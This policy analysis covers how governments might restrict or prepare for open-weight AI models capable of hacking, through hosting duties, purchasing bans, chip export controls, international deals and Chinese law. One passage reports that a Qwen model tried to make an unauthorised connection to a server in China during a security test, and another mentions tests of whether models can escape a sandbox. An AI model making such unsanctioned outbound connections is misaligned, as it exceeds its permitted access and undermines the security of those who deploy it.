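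Blocking a service does not remove the model's weights from circulation. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. Italians could still download DeepSeek's R1 model from Hugging Face. Banning a model would mostly affect law-abiding businesses, because criminals can download the weights from a site abroad. The threat of a ban could still influence a developer before a release, if losing European customers would cost more than delaying the release by a few months.

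### Duties on cloud and hosting companies

Most users of the largest open models rely on a hosting company for the hardware. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised processors that run AI, for Kimi K3. They also describe a July letter in which the Little Tech Association, which represents start-ups, identified hosting companies as the place for identity checks, usage logs and limits on requests. A law could require hosts to adopt these measures and cut off attackers. It would cover a Chinese model on an American server without any help from China.

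American proposals have been more modest. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with malicious hacking. The department had not finished the rule when President Biden left office a year later. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse but not require it, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The bill's main aim is to stop China from renting chips it can't buy.

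A company that rents out whole machines may not know which model a customer is running, and might have to look through the customer's data to find out. Criminals can also rent machines in a country that places no legal duties on hosting companies. At an assumed $3 an hour per accelerator, renting 64 would cost about $4,600 a day, which a successful ransomware gang could afford. Hosting duties would therefore be most useful against casual attackers, and only until similar models can run on cheaper machines.

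Lawmakers could also place duties on sites that distribute weights, such as Hugging Face. A site could hold back a dangerous model until someone had tested it, which would be more useful than removing it later. But a Chinese developer can publish the same files on ModelScope, a similar site run by Alibaba in China.

### Government purchasing bans

Texas banned DeepSeek from state government devices in January 2025, and Australia banned it from federal ones a few days later. The concerns were mostly about spying and data. In November 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, raised a newer concern in a letter on the Senate Commerce Committee's website (2026). The AI company Cohere had reported that one of Alibaba's Qwen models tried to make an unauthorised connection to a server in China during a security test. The senators acknowledged that this did not establish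 deliberate malice.

A purchasing ban can protect the government's own systems, but it doesn't stop criminals from using the same model. It also puts little pressure on a Chinese developer that sells almost nothing to Western governments, and much more on an American developer that hopes for federal contracts.

Bans also need to distinguish between a service that a Chinese company runs and a copy of its model that an American company runs on its own machines. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the Little Tech Association wanted stricter purchasing rules only where a foreign adversary kept control, remote access or exposure to the data. That seems sensible, provided the American company blocks connections like the one Cohere saw. A ban on all use of Chinese models would be very disruptive. In a survey cited in the letter, nearly half of the responding start-ups ran most of their work on open-weight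 models.

### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022 to limit what Chinese companies can train, but those companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop these rentals.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Data centres must check who owns their customers. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

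Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because chips sent there might end up elsewhere. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. The department says it may penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports.

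Congress may go further through the annual defence bill. The text, which runs to more than 4,000 pages, came out on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, describe three chip measures:

- *Control over exports.* Congress would gain power over exports of advanced chips, and Nvidia could not sell its Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The US government would still allow sales of the older H200 chips case by case, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.
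- *Tracking.* Businesses would have to keep track of their chips, to make smuggling harder.
- *Chipmaking equipment.* The MATCH Act would push allies to sell China less of the machinery that makes chips. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said this version was softer than the original.

The bill would also have the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to AI chips. The November rule controls shipments of chips to data centres, so the licence requirement would add a direct control on renting chips.

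These chip measures have a better chance of becoming law than any of the AI safety bills because they may be added to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on 3 December that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed them. China had already objected in July, when *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that lawmakers were moving to add the measures to the bill.

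The effect of chip controls on hacking is doubtful. After four years of them, a Chinese open-weight model still matched Mythos 5 within five months. Chinese developers might have caught up sooner without the controls, but nobody can measure that. A chip shortage can also encourage developers to release models openly, as it may have with Moonshot's Kimi K3.

Developers also need fewer chips over time. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. At that rate, by the end of an 18-month ban, a Chinese company with no new chips could train a model that would take nearly five times as much computing power today (2^(18/8) ≈ 4.8). The ban would slow the development of new models, but attackers could keep using the ones they already have.

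### International agreements

During the Cold War, Western countries restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called COCOM. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that COCOM dealt with machines and blueprints, which are easier to control than software. American limits on exporting strong encryption failed in the 1990s because anyone could copy the code almost for free, and the same is true of open weights.

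COCOM's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, does not include China. Its members agreed in 2013 to control exports of "intrusion software", and security researchers protested that they might need a licence just to report a flaw to a foreign company. In 2017 the members exempted reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. An agreement on AI models that can hack would need similar exemptions.

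The United States and China have made a deal about hacking before. In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its own companies. Researchers saw fewer Chinese break-ins over the following year, although the decline had started before the deal. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of violating the agreement.

President Trump met Xi in September 2026 while Senate Democrats pressed him over China policy, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Trump ruled out cooperation with China on AI safety soon afterwards. If that changed, the two countries could start by promising that developers will give software makers early access to any model that is good at hacking before publishing its weights. China would benefit because its hospitals and banks also run Linux. Outsiders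 could check this promise far more easily than a limit on training.

### What China requires of its own developers

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures, took effect in August 2023. If a provider discovers that someone is using its service for illegal activity, Article 14 requires it to warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep records and tell the authorities. This covers cyberattacks, because hacking is illegal in China. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms, but these checks mostly concern unlawful content.

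The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop models without offering such a service. Moonshot and Z.ai both run chatbots in China, so they have to follow the measures there. But the measures do not clearly apply when they publish weights for people abroad, and neither company can monitor or cut off people who run the downloaded weights themselves.

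China's Cybersecurity Law prohibits supplying programs made specifically for breaking into networks, or knowingly helping an attacker. The ban on such programs would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model, though prosecutors might have a slightly better case against Z.ai, which trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities. Amendments in force since January 2026 provide for stronger state monitoring of AI risks and supervision of AI safety, but don't specify new duties for developers.

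China's 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities may matter more in practice. A company that finds a flaw in its own product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. The ministry passes these reports to the police and the national cyber-emergency centre, so the Chinese state may know about a flaw before a fix exists. The rules also forbid anyone to share details of unpublished flaws with foreigners other than the product's maker. If a Chinese model found thousands of zero-days, its developer could tell Microsoft about the ones in Windows but could not share the whole list with a foreign coalition of defenders.

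A government-backed AI safety framework from September 2025 warns that criminals could adapt open models, but it is only guidance. None of these texts requires developers to test how well a model can hack before publishing its weights.

China could change this quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski mention that it might restrict future models if attackers used one against Chinese interests. It already requires companies to get permission to export certain technologies, and in 2020 it added recommendation algorithms to that list, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok.

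### Preparing for wide access

Better defences help against any model, including those that nobody can recall. On 13 October 2026, Cantwell and Rounds asked the White House for a national response that included standards, testing, auditing and defensive AI. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's summary of their letter, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they wanted the Commerce Department's testing body to have enough money and experts, and the national laboratories to be able to test models independently. Johnson (2026) reports in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* that they also wanted more rigorous tests of whether models can escape a sandbox.

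The senators were more specific about defence in their November letter. They proposed a national "grand challenge" to reduce the time between discovering a serious flaw and protecting effectively against it. Independent measurements would show how quickly fixes arrived and whether they worked. The senators wanted the tools to reach hospitals, utilities, small businesses and government agencies as well as the largest technology companies. They asked the White House to specify the resources and legal powers needed, but did not propose a budget.

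The senators wrote that testing and installing a fix can take weeks or months. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days after a fix came out to repair half of the flaws on the US government's list of those under active attack. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published a fix for the flaw it exploited, but it still disrupted at least 80 of the 236 health trusts in England, and hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments.

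AI can speed up part of this work. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a two-year US government competition, which ended in August 2025, where automated systems found and patched flaws in real open-source software. But if a software maker takes 20 days to write a fix and a hospital takes 55 days to install it, cutting the first stage to two days would reduce the total from 75 days to 57, or by about a quarter. The hospital may have good reason to be slow, since it has to check that the fix doesn't break a scanner or a records system. It would gain more from spare equipment, technicians and temporary protection that blocks an attack until the fix is in place than from a faster fix.

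Governments can also require safer software. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with digital elements on the European market, including foreign ones. From September 2026, makers must report flaws that attackers are exploiting. From December 2027, they must also design products securely and supply security updates, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. Such a law is easier to enforce than one on open weights, because most software makers have sales to lose. It will do little to protect the old equipment that many hospitals and water companies already own.

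These organisations also need money. In 2021 Congress set aside $1 billion over four years for state and local cybersecurity. The United States has about 90,000 local governments, counting school and water districts. An equal share would have been less than $3,000 a year, which would not pay for one technician.

Early access is cheaper to provide. Project Glasswing left out most hospitals and local governments, but a law could reserve places in such programmes for organisations that maintain software for many hospitals or towns.

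### What US restrictions do to allied defenders

Defenders outside the United States cannot be sure of early access. When the US government restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June, Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, even if they used the models through another company's cloud. The more widely used model became available abroad again on 1 July, but the US government allowed the more specialised one only for approved American institutions and certain trusted partners.

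The restriction did not stop attackers from using open-weight models or stolen accounts, so a hospital in an allied country could lose its best defensive tool while its attackers kept theirs. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with GPS. Despite decades of alliance with the United States, Europe spent billions on its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because the United States could deny others the use of GPS.

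Few countries could do the same with frontier AI, since the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind it. Woodward and Rogoyski instead advise allies to use at least two suppliers, keep a copy of an open-weight model on their own machines, and practise switching to it. They estimate that the computers for this would cost a country from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The best open-weight model available may well be Chinese, so if the United States restricted Chinese open-weight models and pressed allies to follow, it could also weaken its allies' fallback.

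Woodward and Rogoyski concede that they are generalising from one episode, and that access partly returned within weeks. They want the United States to publish its criteria for restricting a model and to keep access open for allied security agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders. Congress could write both requirements into any law that lets officials block a model, and could also require advance notice to allies.
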